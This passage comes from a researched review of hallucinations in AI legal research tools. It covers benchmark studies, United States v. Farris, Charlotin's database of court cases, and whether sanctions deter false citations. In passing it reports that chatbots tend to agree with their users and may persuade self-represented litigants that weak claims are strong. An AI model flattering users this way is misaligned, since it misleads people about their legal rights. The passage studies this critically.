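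GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions when working without documents, a figure that LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) repeats. The researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably raised its rate by discouraging it from abstaining.

Part of the improvement came from the tools answering less often. Excluding incomplete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers contained a hallucination, compared with about 45% for each of the Thomson Reuters products. Magesh and colleagues found that the answers the two Thomson Reuters products gave were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

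Each product listed the documents it had retrieved, so the researchers could often infer what had gone wrong. For each product, the next table gives the share of hallucinated answers that each cause contributed to. One answer could have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
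| The authority did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned badly or misread a source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Multiplying these shares by the hallucination rates shows that Westlaw's chatbot did worse mainly because of bad reasoning. Poor searches contributed to errors in about 8% of all Lexis+ AI's answers and 7% of Westlaw's, so the two were about equally good at finding documents. Bad reasoning contributed to errors in about 5% of Lexis+ AI's answers and 20% of Westlaw's, so a better search engine would have fixed only a minority of Westlaw's errors. Length may explain some of the gap in reasoning errors, since Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219.

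Some of the misreadings were elementary. Westlaw's chatbot gave the opposite of the actual holding in *Robers v. United States*, a Supreme Court case about what counts as returned property when a borrower has committed fraud. Another of its answers described the Nebraska Supreme Court as reversing the United States Supreme Court on federal law, which no state court can do. It also attributed a nonexistent paragraph to the federal bankruptcy rules, so retrieval had not eliminated fabrication either.

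The products were most accurate on questions that rested on a false premise, and Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's chatbot often corrected the user. A request like Schwartz's, for cases that may not exist, might have gone better with one of them. However, GPT-4 also handled false-premise questions well, so retrieval may not be the reason for the products' accuracy.

### The dispute over the Westlaw product

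When the researchers released their first results in May 2024, they had tested Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI but not yet Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and Thomson Reuters complained that they had used the wrong product. Ask Practical Law AI searches guides written by the company's lawyers, not cases and statutes. In Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial*, Emily Colbert, who manages the product, wrote that her team had designed it to decline questions outside that material, including many of those in the study. This design accounts for the 62% of answers that were incomplete, but not for the 17% that were hallucinated.

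LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) fairly criticized Magesh and colleagues for quoting Dahn's "nearly zero" remark against Thomson Reuters when the remark was about AI-Assisted Research, a product they had not tested. They reply that they had asked for access three times and the company had refused. They say the company granted access after their first release, while Colbert says it did so in the days before.

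The researchers tested AI-Assisted Research in late May, and it hallucinated about twice as often as the product Thomson Reuters had called unsuitable. Dahn replied that internal testing showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). LexisNexis also said its own research had found a lower hallucination rate, as Lerner reported for Law360 Pulse.

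Both sets of figures could be right, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately asked hard questions and do not claim that their rates apply to everyday use. But lawyers need the most help with hard questions. Even 90% accuracy also leaves one answer in ten wrong.

These numbers are all out of date. LexisNexis had released a second version of its product before the study was published, and Westlaw's chatbot appeared to run on GPT-4. The publishers now sell Lexis+ with Protégé and Westlaw with CoCounsel, according to the New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts*. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution for this reason. In *When AI Hallucinations Hit the Courtroom*, Thomson Reuters now advertises accuracy above 95% for tools built on curated legal databases. Buyers should want to see the current products pass an independent test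 before accepting that figure.

### Later tests

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of people using the tools. In October and November 2024, 127 law students from Michigan and Minnesota each did six tasks, such as writing to a client, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint (Michigan Law, 2025). Each student did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview (an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering) and two with Vincent AI, a retrieval product from vLex.

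Both tools improved the quality of the work and raised productivity on five of the six tasks, with statistically significant gains of 50% to 130%. The model without a legal database, o1-preview, added depth to the analysis. According to the researchers' summary, Vincent did not introduce more hallucinations. vLex announced in *Ready for Primetime* (2025) that Vincent had hallucinated less than the students, but the summary does not support that stronger claim.

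This is encouraging for retrieval, but it does not give an error rate for Vincent alone. The students could correct the tool's mistakes, so the trial measured the students and the tool together. Some of the tasks also needed little case law, since contracts seldom cite any.

A third test, reported in *VLAIR* (2025) by the evaluation company Vals AI, compared retrieval products with a general chatbot that could search the web. Law firms supplied 200 research questions with model answers, and Vals AI later dropped one question. In July 2025 Vals AI put the questions to ChatGPT and three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Practising lawyers answered the same questions using any research tool except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up half the overall score, the quality of the cited sources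 40%, and clarity and suitability 10%.

The legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. The legal products averaged six points more than ChatGPT for the quality of their sources. A specialised database thus improved the citations but not the accuracy of the answers. All four products scored higher overall (74% to 78%) than the lawyers (69%). The lawyers may have scored lower partly because their answers were shorter and sometimes left out points that the model answers included.

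Scores averaged 14 points lower on questions about more than one jurisdiction, even though the prompts named the jurisdictions to search. A lawyer using these products would often have to identify those jurisdictions without help. When ChatGPT could not find a particular judgment or law, it sometimes reported this and then answered from its training, which reintroduces the risk that retrieval is meant to remove.

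The largest publishers are missing from the results, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes. Vals AI let companies withdraw before publication, and at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Companies with poor scores have more reason to withdraw, so the published scores may make the industry's products look better than they are. At least one of the participants is also a Vals AI customer.

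None of these tests isolates what a model does when the search has failed. Demir's 2026 experiment on missing holdings, discussed earlier, comes closer. Where Demir removed the correct holding, the replacement was a real holding from another case with similar wording, much like what a poor search would return. All six generative models could have answered "none", but even the most cautious often chose a wrong holding. These are cheaper models, and Demir ran them at low reasoning settings, so stronger ones may do better. But the experiment suggests that when a search returns a similar but wrong holding, models often cite it.

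### *United States v. Farris*

In *Farris*, a retrieval company's product contributed to a brief that misled a federal appeals court. John Farris pleaded guilty in a Kentucky drug-trafficking case, and the judge applied a two-level increase under the federal Sentencing Guidelines because Farris had played a leading role. Farris appealed the increase. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, filed the main brief in October 2025, according to the AI Incident Database, and later filed a reply brief.

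In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit judges first became suspicious because of the name of a computer file, "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the sources cited.

| Source cited | What the brief claimed | What the judges found |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary to the Sentencing Guidelines | It states that "mere presence or knowledge" does not make someone a participant | The quoted words are not there |
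| *United States v. Washington* | The court reversed a similar increase, because helping without making decisions was not enough | The quoted words are not there, and the court upheld the increase |
| *United States v. Anthony* | The court set aside an increase because nothing showed that the defendant had directed anyone | The quoted words are not there. The court acted on a narrow point about counting, and the defendant had conceded being a director and supervisor |

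The judges also searched for similar wording elsewhere and found none, which made an innocent mix-up between sources unlikely. On 23 February 2026 the court ordered Howe to supply copies of every authority and explain how he had written the briefs.

Howe answered on time and said that a member of his staff had uploaded documents from the trial court to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft. Howe then spent six hours adding to it in the same file, and he repeated the process for the reply. He had acquired CoCounsel only in August 2025, was unfamiliar with it and had never used it this way for an appeal. He admitted that AI had generated the false quotations, that his briefs misstated both holdings and that he had not checked the draft properly. He told the court that nobody had disciplined him in forty years of practice.

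The judges credited his candour but still removed him from the case and denied him any pay for the appeal. They referred him to the circuit's chief judge for possible discipline and sent the opinion to the Kentucky bar. They rejected the idea that real citations excused the briefs, and cited *Hallucination-Free?* to show that lawyers must understand a tool's risks even when it comes from a trusted provider.

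The errors also harmed Farris, who had done nothing wrong in the appeal. The court locked the briefs, appointed another lawyer and restarted the briefing, so by April 2026 it had still not considered whether his sentence was too long.

All three sources exist, so confirming that they exist would not have caught any of these errors. Searching them for the quoted words would have exposed all three false quotations, and reading *Washington* would have shown that the court upheld the increase. It is unclear from the opinion whether CoCounsel retrieved *Washington* and *Anthony* and misreported them, or wrote about them from the model's training. Either way, the product of a company that owns one of the best legal databases produced a draft with false quotations attributed to cases in that database.

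### Other cases involving legal research products

Demir cites the October 2026 filings that relied on a Westlaw AI tool. Those filings are from *Mercante v. Tarzia*, a federal case in New York. The judges in *Fletcher* did not trace the false quotations to Casetext or vLex, the AI products Hersh had named.

Lawyers also mention these products when explaining errors. In *Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect, P.C.* (2026), a judge of the New York Supreme Court, Suffolk County, held a sanctions hearing over a brief for an architect. A junior lawyer had apparently used AI to write it, failed to check the result and falsely denied using AI. Her supervisor believed that the firm had recently acquired a version of Westlaw with AI features, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. That belief may explain why he was less careful, but it does not establish that Westlaw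 produced the errors.

In *Flycatcher*, the trademark case that ended in a default judgment, the defendant's lawyer, Steven Feldman, said he had collected some of his citations while he had access to Casetext's CoCounsel. He then gave up his subscription because of the cost and said he could not verify them. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026) reports that Feldman filed non-existent cases or misattributed quotations on three occasions. He could have used CourtListener's free lookup to check whether many of the cases existed, wherever the citations came from.

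Vaquill AI, a software vendor, counted 587 entries about American lawyers in Charlotin's database and found that 117 of them named a tool. Roughly 30 to 40 of those named a product sold to lawyers, and about 57 named ChatGPT or another GPT model. These figures show that *Farris* is not an isolated case, but they cannot show which kind of tool is safer, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with each.

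### Real authority that does not apply

Suppose someone has lost a federal lawsuit against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks a research tool whether the deadline for appealing is 30 days. The tool's answer is yes, with a citation to Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). That rule exists and gives 30 days to appeal in an ordinary civil case. But the next subparagraph, 4(a)(1)(B), allows 60 days if one side is the federal government or one of its agencies. A reader who saw the tool's answer on day 40 might abandon an appeal with 20 days left to file it.

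The example comes from Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, who argue that researchers should judge legal hallucination by whether the law licenses a claim, which they call legal warrant. They write it as a relation W(c, a, k) between a claim c, an authority a and a legal context k. The context includes the jurisdiction, the date, the stage of the case and the kind of user. A claim has warrant when its authority meets five conditions:

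- it exists;
- it supports the claim;
- it applies in that context;
- it is current on the relevant date;
- it has the status that the answer gives it, so that a dissent, for example, does not appear as binding law.

The 30-day answer cites a rule that exists, is relevant, and does provide for 30 days, so it passes a narrow test of support. It is wrong because the rule does not govern this reader's case. The same answer and citation would have been right if the reader had lost to a private company.

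Better retrieval would help here. A product that split the rule by subparagraph might fetch (A) without (B), while one that kept them together would give the model both. The model would still have to identify the Department of Veterans Affairs as a federal agency. If the reader had not named the other party, no database could have supplied that fact. Taranukhin and Shwartz would have the tool ask who the other party was, or give both deadlines and explain when each applies. A general refusal would avoid a false statement but also withhold a rule that the tool could have stated correctly.

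To test their scheme, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote six difficult questions with three possible answers to each, and labelled 42 pairs of claims and authorities. The answers that gave the default rule cited real, relevant sources but still often lacked warrant. Because Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote the answers themselves, the exercise shows that graders can apply the distinction, but not how often products fail the test.

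This use of "hallucination" is arguably too broad, since most people would say that a lawyer who overlooked the 60-day rule had made a legal mistake, not hallucinated. But a reader given the wrong deadline suffers the same loss whatever the mistake is called. Taranukhin and Shwartz also leave room for advocacy. A brief may ask a court to extend or change the law, as long as it presents the proposal as an argument and discloses the authority against it.

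### How retrieval affects each kind of error

Retrieval reduces fabricated citations most, because the model can copy a reference it would otherwise have to guess. In Fan and colleagues' questions about scientific papers, web search removed most of the failed references. The model can still fabricate citations, as the imaginary bankruptcy paragraph showed, particularly when a search finds nothing and the model answers from training.

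False quotations should be almost as easy to prevent, but retrieval alone does not prevent them. Even with the right passage in its prompt, a model generates the quotation token by token and may change the words. Software could instead copy the quotation from the database, or check the model's quotation against the source before showing the answer. If CoCounsel had such a safeguard in 2025, it did not stop the three false quotations in Howe's brief.

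Retrieval largely fails to stop models from misrepresenting authority. In the same test by Fan and colleagues, claims that the cited source did not support fell proportionally less, especially for GPT-5.2. Most of the Westlaw errors in *Hallucination-Free?* involved misreading or bad reasoning, often when the tool had retrieved useful documents. Calvert notes that the Fifth Circuit described a similar pattern in filings in February 2026, writing that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law. Retrieval may be one reason, although better models could have the same effect.

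The stochastic-parrot critics predicted this difference, but the statistical account predicts it too. A model given a reference doesn't have to guess it, but it can still misread a holding when it has the information it needs. The accounts differ on what should happen as models improve. If developers can train models to read more carefully and to abstain when the search has failed, the remaining errors should fall. The evidence from the 2024 products and one 2025 brief is not enough to settle this.

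Retrieval lets lawyers spend less time checking whether a case exists. They still have to read the case, which becomes the most important part of the checking, and the remaining errors take the longest to find.

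## What court records show about false citations

Court records show who files false citations, what courts do about them and how far the errors spread, but they cannot measure how often models invent cases. The largest collection of these records is Damien Charlotin's AI Hallucination Cases.

### What the database includes and leaves out

Charlotin started the database in April 2025, when he realised while teaching that there was little data on legal hallucinations. According to Robert, he finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details. A case qualifies if a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark and found, or implied, that a party had relied on invented material. An opponent's allegation is not enough. Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved, and he describes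 this as a judgment call.

The oldest entries in the database are varied. Several predate *Mata*, the June 2023 case that many people think of as the first of this kind. In April 2023 Brazil's Superior Electoral Court fined a lawyer 2,604 reais over a filing that included a fable co-written with ChatGPT. In May an appeals court in Western Australia found fictitious authorities in the papers of a man representing himself. An entry from Manchester that month is based on a report in a legal magazine, and Charlotin notes that the court may never have made a formal decision. The total therefore includes some material other than false citations and at least one case that may lack a ruling.

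The database leaves out far more, including false citations that nobody notices, those that a lawyer quietly withdraws after a call from the other side, and those that a judge mentions only in passing. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) recounts a near miss in *Lacey v. State Farm*, where Judge Michael Wilner admitted that the authorities in a brief had persuaded him, or "at least intrigued" him. He looked them up to learn more and found that they did not exist. If he hadn't checked, he might have cited the invented cases in his order, and *Lacey* would not be in the database.

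### Growth, and a possible decline in 2026

| Date | Cases listed | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about 712 | |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.4 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

The total more than tripled in under eleven months, but the number of new cases seems to have fallen during 2026. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. He also thinks hallucinations are not a major problem, and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." His calm is more persuasive because he offers an automated citation checker developed from the database, and would benefit commercially from alarm.

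Some of the decline will probably disappear as late entries come in. When Demir consulted the database in October, it listed 2,203 cases, 1,264 from 2026 and 939 from earlier years. It had held only about 712 cases at the end of 2025, so roughly 230 older cases were added late, raising the total for those years by about a third. Only 86 more entries, or 23%, would bring the third quarter of 2026 level with the first.

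The daily rate of additions is a useful check on the decline because it includes late entries when they arrive. It has also slowed, which suggests that the decline is partly real. But the last figure in the table would be too low if the magazine took its total from the database some time before publication, and additions could also have slowed because Charlotin had less time to search.

If better models are responsible, the improvement must have come from the newest or most expensive ones, because Liu and colleagues found that the free version of ChatGPT invented more citations in late 2025 than in mid-2024. In the Thai test, the best models of late 2026 almost never invented statutes, and some filers have presumably moved to them. Judges may also have stopped writing about false citations because they are now familiar, which would reduce the count even if the filings had not changed.

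A tracker of UK cases kept by Matthew Lee, an English barrister, grew from 76 cases in early September (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, Lee, 2026) to 100 eight weeks later (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee, 2026). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 affected cases in 2026, according to *England and Wales Courts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The counts differ because Lee covers the whole United Kingdom over several years and includes suspected cases. The Bureau also counted other misuses of AI, including a case in which a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for a "tear-jerking" victim statement.

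### Filers, errors and tools

Of the 2,184 cases listed on 10 October, 1,492 (68%) were American, and the rest came from dozens of other countries. Charlotin told Robert that American court information is easier to obtain, so the percentage reflects access to records as well as the behaviour of American filers.

Vaquill AI, the software vendor, downloaded the data and sorted the American entries. Self-represented litigants accounted for 885 of them (59%), lawyers for 587 (39%), and experts, judges, prosecutors and others for about 20. Most of the lawyers' cases were ordinary litigation, including 135 about contracts, 76 about torts (civil wrongs such as negligence), 68 about civil rights and 61 about employment.

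The record contains much less information about which tools lawyers used. Of the 587 entries for lawyers, 466 list the tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Among the general chatbots named, ChatGPT appears most often, well ahead of Claude (14 entries), Copilot (6) and Gemini (5). ChatGPT's popularity probably explains much of that lead. Lawyers who blame a well-known chatbot may also get more sympathy than those who cannot say where the cases came from.

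In Demir's October reading, 933 of the 2,203 matters (42%) involved misrepresented authority. The true share is probably higher, because this is the hardest kind of error to spot. But lawyers overstated holdings long before chatbots existed, and the database may include some exaggerations that lawyers wrote themselves, because a judge suspected AI.

Deleting a fake citation or quotation can leave the false statement of law in place. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery. The defendants complained that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented rules. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief without checking the citations, and filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. In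 *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an earlier case in Oregon federal court, lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that those cases had supported. According to Vaquill AI, the court called that a coverup.

### Which lawyers are caught

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn used the database to find out what kinds of lawyers file these errors. She downloaded the American entries on 9 October 2025, kept those involving lawyers or paralegals, and removed a duplicate and two cases that actually involved self-represented litigants. That left 114 cases decided between June 2023 and early October 2025. She then read the orders, identified who had filed the errors and looked up the size of each firm.

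The cases involved 129 firms and government offices, because some filings had lawyers from more than one.

| Size of practice | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 40% |
| More than 25 lawyers | 11 | 9% |
| Government | 2 | 2% |

Lawyers for plaintiffs were responsible in 56% of the cases and lawyers for defendants in 31%. The rest, such as bankruptcy and family matters, did not fit either category. The tool was identified in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved some version of ChatGPT. Pfefferkorn concludes that the typical case involves a solo or small practice using ChatGPT for a plaintiff.

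The sample cannot show whether small firms are more careless than large ones. Pfefferkorn describes the American profession as dominated by solo and small practices, so they would supply most of the cases even if every lawyer were equally likely to err. To compare the risks, one would need to know how many briefs each kind of firm files and how many of those involve AI. Comparing plaintiffs' lawyers with defence lawyers would require the same figures. False citations may also be caught more often when a solo lawyer sues a large company, because the defence team has the staff and subscriptions to look up every case.

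Pfefferkorn's analysis also has smaller limits. She sometimes had to guess that a lawyer worked alone, for instance from a firm name and the lack of a website. She left out errors by expert witnesses, which excluded at least one prominent case. Her sample ends before most of the cases now in the database were added.

Her explanation for the pattern is still plausible. A lawyer without junior colleagues, a librarian or a full research subscription has more reason to use a cheap chatbot and less help checking its output. Schwartz fits this description because his firm's subscription gave him limited access to federal cases.

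### Large firms, prosecutors and judges

Well-resourced firms also fail to check their filings. Two of Pfefferkorn's eleven larger firms had more than a thousand lawyers. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known firms on Wall Street, apologised to a court for hallucinations in a filing. Lou and Shin cite errors by prominent firms that month as evidence that even sophisticated users have not solved the problem. Brinsa reports that the lawyer in *Leiske* chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and that the firm already had rules on using AI and had given training to over 200 of its staff. In view of these precautions, the judge spared the firm and ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself.

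American courts rely heavily on each side to expose the other's mistakes, as Avianca's lawyers did in *Mata*. That safeguard weakens when both sides file false citations, as they did in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, decided in June 2026. A judge then has to find the errors without help from either side.

Errors by government lawyers are more troubling, because the government may be trying to imprison someone and judges tend to trust its accounts of the law. Brinsa describes a Justice Department lawyer who, when challenged over a filing, told the court he had submitted a draft by mistake. In England, a senior crown prosecutor cited an invented precedent to the High Court, and two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to an extract in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a post on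 the blog The Cedar Lounge Revolution. Pfefferkorn's download from a year earlier included no American prosecutors.

In *Payne v. State*, from May 2026, a Georgia prosecutor's false citations ended up in a trial court's order. The same thing had happened in another Georgia case, *Shahid v. Esaam*, which Rodriguez describes. A woman asked the court to reopen her divorce because her husband had not properly notified her of the case. The judge refused in an order that the husband's lawyer had written, which cited cases that did not exist. American trial judges often ask the winning side to draft the order, which saves time but can lead them to sign orders containing unchecked citations. On appeal, the husband's lawyer defended the order with eleven more citations that were invented or irrelevant. The Court of Appeals fined the lawyer $2,500.

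Judges' offices have also produced false material. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out serious errors in them. In later letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity. Both drafts had gone out before the usual review. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because of false authorities.

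More false citations in judges' orders seem likely, since over 60% of federal judges now use AI tools in their work, according to a Northwestern University study cited by ComplexDiscovery. A false citation in an order does more damage than one in a brief because it can decide the case, and later lawyers may cite the order as genuine authority. Lawyers can appeal or ask the judge to withdraw the order, but they have to notice the error first, and the winning side has little reason to look for one.

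These incidents support the view that whoever signs a document must answer for it, but they also show that people are held accountable unevenly. Judges fine lawyers for invented citations, while Judges Neals and Wingate withdrew their own orders and changed their procedures.

### Self-represented litigants

People without lawyers account for most of the American cases, but that share should be compared with how often they appear in court. Lou and Shin report that 27% of federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019 had at least one self-represented party. In state courts, which receive about twenty million civil cases a year, the figure is around three-quarters. In New York eviction cases in 2013, 98% of tenants had no lawyer. Whether 59% of the database is disproportionately high therefore depends on the mix of courts it covers and on how many of their cases involve written briefs, since many state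 cases end without one.

These litigants are also less able to catch the errors. They seldom have Westlaw or LexisNexis, and many do not know that a chatbot can make up a case, as judges have acknowledged in rulings that Liu and colleagues collect. In one of these, the 2024 Colorado appeal *Al-Hamim v. Star Hearthstone*, the court chose not to penalise a self-represented man for his invented citations, but warned that it might not be so lenient with the next person. Other courts have been harsher. In June 2023, a week before the *Mata* sanctions, a court in Maine dismissed a self-represented litigant's complaint over invented cases and ordered the litigant to pay the other side's fees and costs.

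Courts have good reasons to be lenient with people who represent themselves. Rule 11 requires an inquiry that is reasonable under the circumstances, and a tenant with a phone is less able to check a citation than a litigator with a law library. Lawyers are also paid for their expertise. But an opponent who has to search for a nonexistent case bears the same expense whoever cited it, and courts that overlook a first offence usually expect the litigant to stop.

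Some people argue that imperfect help is better than none. Without a chatbot, a tenant facing eviction would rarely have a lawyer and would more often write the papers alone or not respond, which can mean losing by default. A model that explains what a summons is and how to answer it could be valuable even if half its case law were wrong. Liu and colleagues cite a bankruptcy court in North Carolina that recognized that self-represented litigants stand to gain the most from AI's ability to widen access to justice.

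The early evidence from federal courts is discouraging. *The New Pro Se* (2026) compares self-represented litigants' complaints that software flagged as AI-written with those it did not flag. The flagged complaints had more citations and looked more like a lawyer's work, but did worse in court. This may be partly because a federal complaint survives mainly by stating facts that make the claim plausible, and citations add little to that. *The New Pro Se* also suggests that people file weaker cases when complaints become easier to produce. They may not realize the cases are weak, because chatbots tend to agree with their users and may convince them that the law is on their side.

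This does not refute the argument for imperfect help. The comparison is between different people with different cases, so it is weak evidence of how the same person would have fared without the chatbot. It also concerns complaints, whereas much of the benefit might lie in meeting deadlines, understanding letters from the other side or deciding not to sue. Someone who decided against filing a hopeless claim because of a chatbot's answers would not appear in the data. The result does undermine the hope that a more professional-looking document will by itself produce a better outcome. If Lou and Shin are right that better models mainly help users who can frame a legal question, those models could even widen the gap between people with and without lawyers.

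Princeton CITP recommends that the guides courts publish for self-represented litigants explain hallucinations, warn of possible penalties and show readers how to check a case. It gives the example of a New Jersey guide from December 2024 that did not mention AI. It also points to Canada, where the free database CanLII holds most court opinions. A Canadian judge can reasonably expect anyone to look up a citation, whereas looking one up in the United States may cost money. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes Shay Elbaum's proposal to make all filers attach copies of any unpublished cases they cite. This would expose many invented cases before they did any harm, but it could also prevent poorer litigants from citing real decisions they cannot afford to download.

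### Whether sanctions deter

Rodriguez argues that penalties under Rule 11 have failed to deter lawyers from citing invented authorities. He cites the growing number of cases since *Mata* and judges who say the penalties are not working. A judge in Indiana wrote in 2025 that earlier penalties "have evidently failed to act as a deterrent". In the cases Rodriguez collected, fines on individual lawyers ranged from $250 to $7,500. He would let judges order payment of the other side's costs more freely, and would hold lawyers to an objective standard of reasonableness even when the judge, rather than the other side, raises the matter. Rule 11 gives a lawyer 21 days to withdraw a filing without penalty, and he would abolish that period for filings that cite invented authorities.

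A rise in recorded cases does not prove that sanctions fail. The count depends on how many filings involve AI, how often those filings contain an uncaught error, how often somebody notices the error, and how often a court then writes about it. Suppose the use of AI doubles and courts become 50% more likely to notice a false citation. The count would triple even if lawyers were just as careful as before. If sanctions also made lawyers a third less likely to file a false citation, the count would still double, even though the sanctions had worked.

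All of these factors did change. In a 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, 54% of lawyers at private firms were using generative AI at work. Judges have started to insist that lawyers check their opponents' citations. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a court in Minneapolis called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not done so, according to the ABA Journal. Charlotin's own work also affects the numbers. Vaquill AI counts 4 cases involving American lawyers from 2023, 14 from 2024 and 207 from 2025, the year he began collecting them. The apparent decline in 2026 might likewise be due to sanctions, better models or judges losing interest.

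Comparing lawyers with self-represented litigants avoids some of these difficulties. Sanctions should worry lawyers more, since they can lose their licences and reputations. If the threat worked well, the number of cases involving lawyers should have grown more slowly than the number involving self-represented litigants. The downloads by Pfefferkorn and Vaquill AI, made almost exactly a year apart, allow a rough test.

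| American cases in the database | October 2025 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-represented litigants | 160 | 885 | 5.5 times |
| Lawyers | 114 | 587 | 5.1 times |

The two groups grew at nearly the same rate. This is weak evidence that the sanctions of that year had no large extra effect on lawyers. Lawyers may have taken up AI faster than other people, which would hide a deterrent effect. Pfefferkorn also cleaned her count by hand, while Vaquill AI did not. Any lawyers whom *Mata* had already frightened into checking their citations would be missing from both columns.

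Small fines might do little to make lawyers check their citations. Suppose checking a brief takes three hours of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour, or $900. In the 158 American lawyer entries that record a sum of more than $1, the median is $3,000. At that amount, a lawyer who thought only about money would check only if the chance of being caught with a false citation exceeded 30%. With a $30,000 penalty, the threshold would be 3%. Few lawyers think only about money, and public embarrassment probably worries them more than the fine. But in this calculation, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the penalty, so the demand in *Nuvola* that opponents check citations may matter as much as larger fines.

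Courts have already imposed some large penalties. Rodriguez mentions a Florida lawyer who had to pay $85,568 in fees and costs over filings in four related cases, and *Couvrette* cost more than $110,000. But only 116 of the 587 lawyer entries record a professional sanction, and a fine cannot deter a lawyer who does not know that the tool invents cases. Lawyers in the early cases often gave that excuse, but someone who chairs an AI subcommittee can hardly claim not to know.

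Bryan Garner, who writes on legal style and usage, disagrees with Rodriguez. He thinks a lawyer who has paid a sanction is unlikely to treat citation-checking as "a dispensable step again". Both could be right, because Garner is describing lawyers who have already been punished, while Rodriguez is mainly concerned with everyone else. There are exceptions to Garner's rule. Five lawyers appeared more than once in Pfefferkorn's sample, one of them in four cases within 30 days. But those four orders came so close together that the lawyer may have filed some of the papers before any court objected.

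In *LeTennier*, a New York case, the appeal papers contained 23 fake citations, and the lawyer filed many of them after learning of the problem, according to the New York State Bar Association. He told the court that 90% of his citations were accurate. The court fined him $5,000 for the fake ones.

Sanctions may influence lawyers' behaviour more after somebody finds an error than before. Adam Feldman's *After the Hallucination* (2026) reviewed 100 recent American cases involving lawyers. Serious errors nearly always brought serious consequences, but lawyers who admitted the problem promptly suffered them much less often than those who misled the court, blamed someone else or repeated the mistake. Those who admitted it promptly may have had less serious errors to admit, though some judges have confirmed that candour affects the sanction. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, from June 2026, the Ninth Circuit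 fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court wrote that it might have imposed lighter sanctions if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they first corrected the brief.

Rodriguez proposes abolishing the 21-day withdrawal period. He expects courts to learn of false citations sooner as a result, because an opponent could ask for costs at once. But the change would also remove the clearest reward for admitting a false citation.

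To settle whether sanctions deter false citations, researchers would need to know how often these occur in all filings, including those no court has noticed. Scientific publishing already has such an audit. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of the citations from 2025 were to works that did not exist. Moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of them. Researchers could similarly audit a random sample of court filings from each year. Filings from before chatbots would show how often people make such errors unaided. Researchers could then compare the rate of false citations in courts before and after a widely reported sanction.

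Another approach would use the fact that federal courts usually assign cases at random among a district's judges. Some judges fine lawyers for an invented case, while others only warn them. If lawyers who drew a strict judge made fewer errors in later filings than those who drew a lenient one, the penalty would be the likely reason. Nobody seems to have published a study of either kind. Lawyer Ex Machina notes that Oliver Roberts has proposed that courts report AI-related sanctions to the office that administers the federal judiciary. That would make the list of sanctions more complete, but it would still omit citations that nobody caught.

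The sample would have to be large. If 1% of filings contained a false citation and sanctions reduced that to 0.75%, researchers would need about 22,000 filings from before the change and 22,000 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If each filing had ten citations, they would have to check 440,000 citations, so the audit would depend on software that can do this reliably.

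## Whether people and software catch the errors

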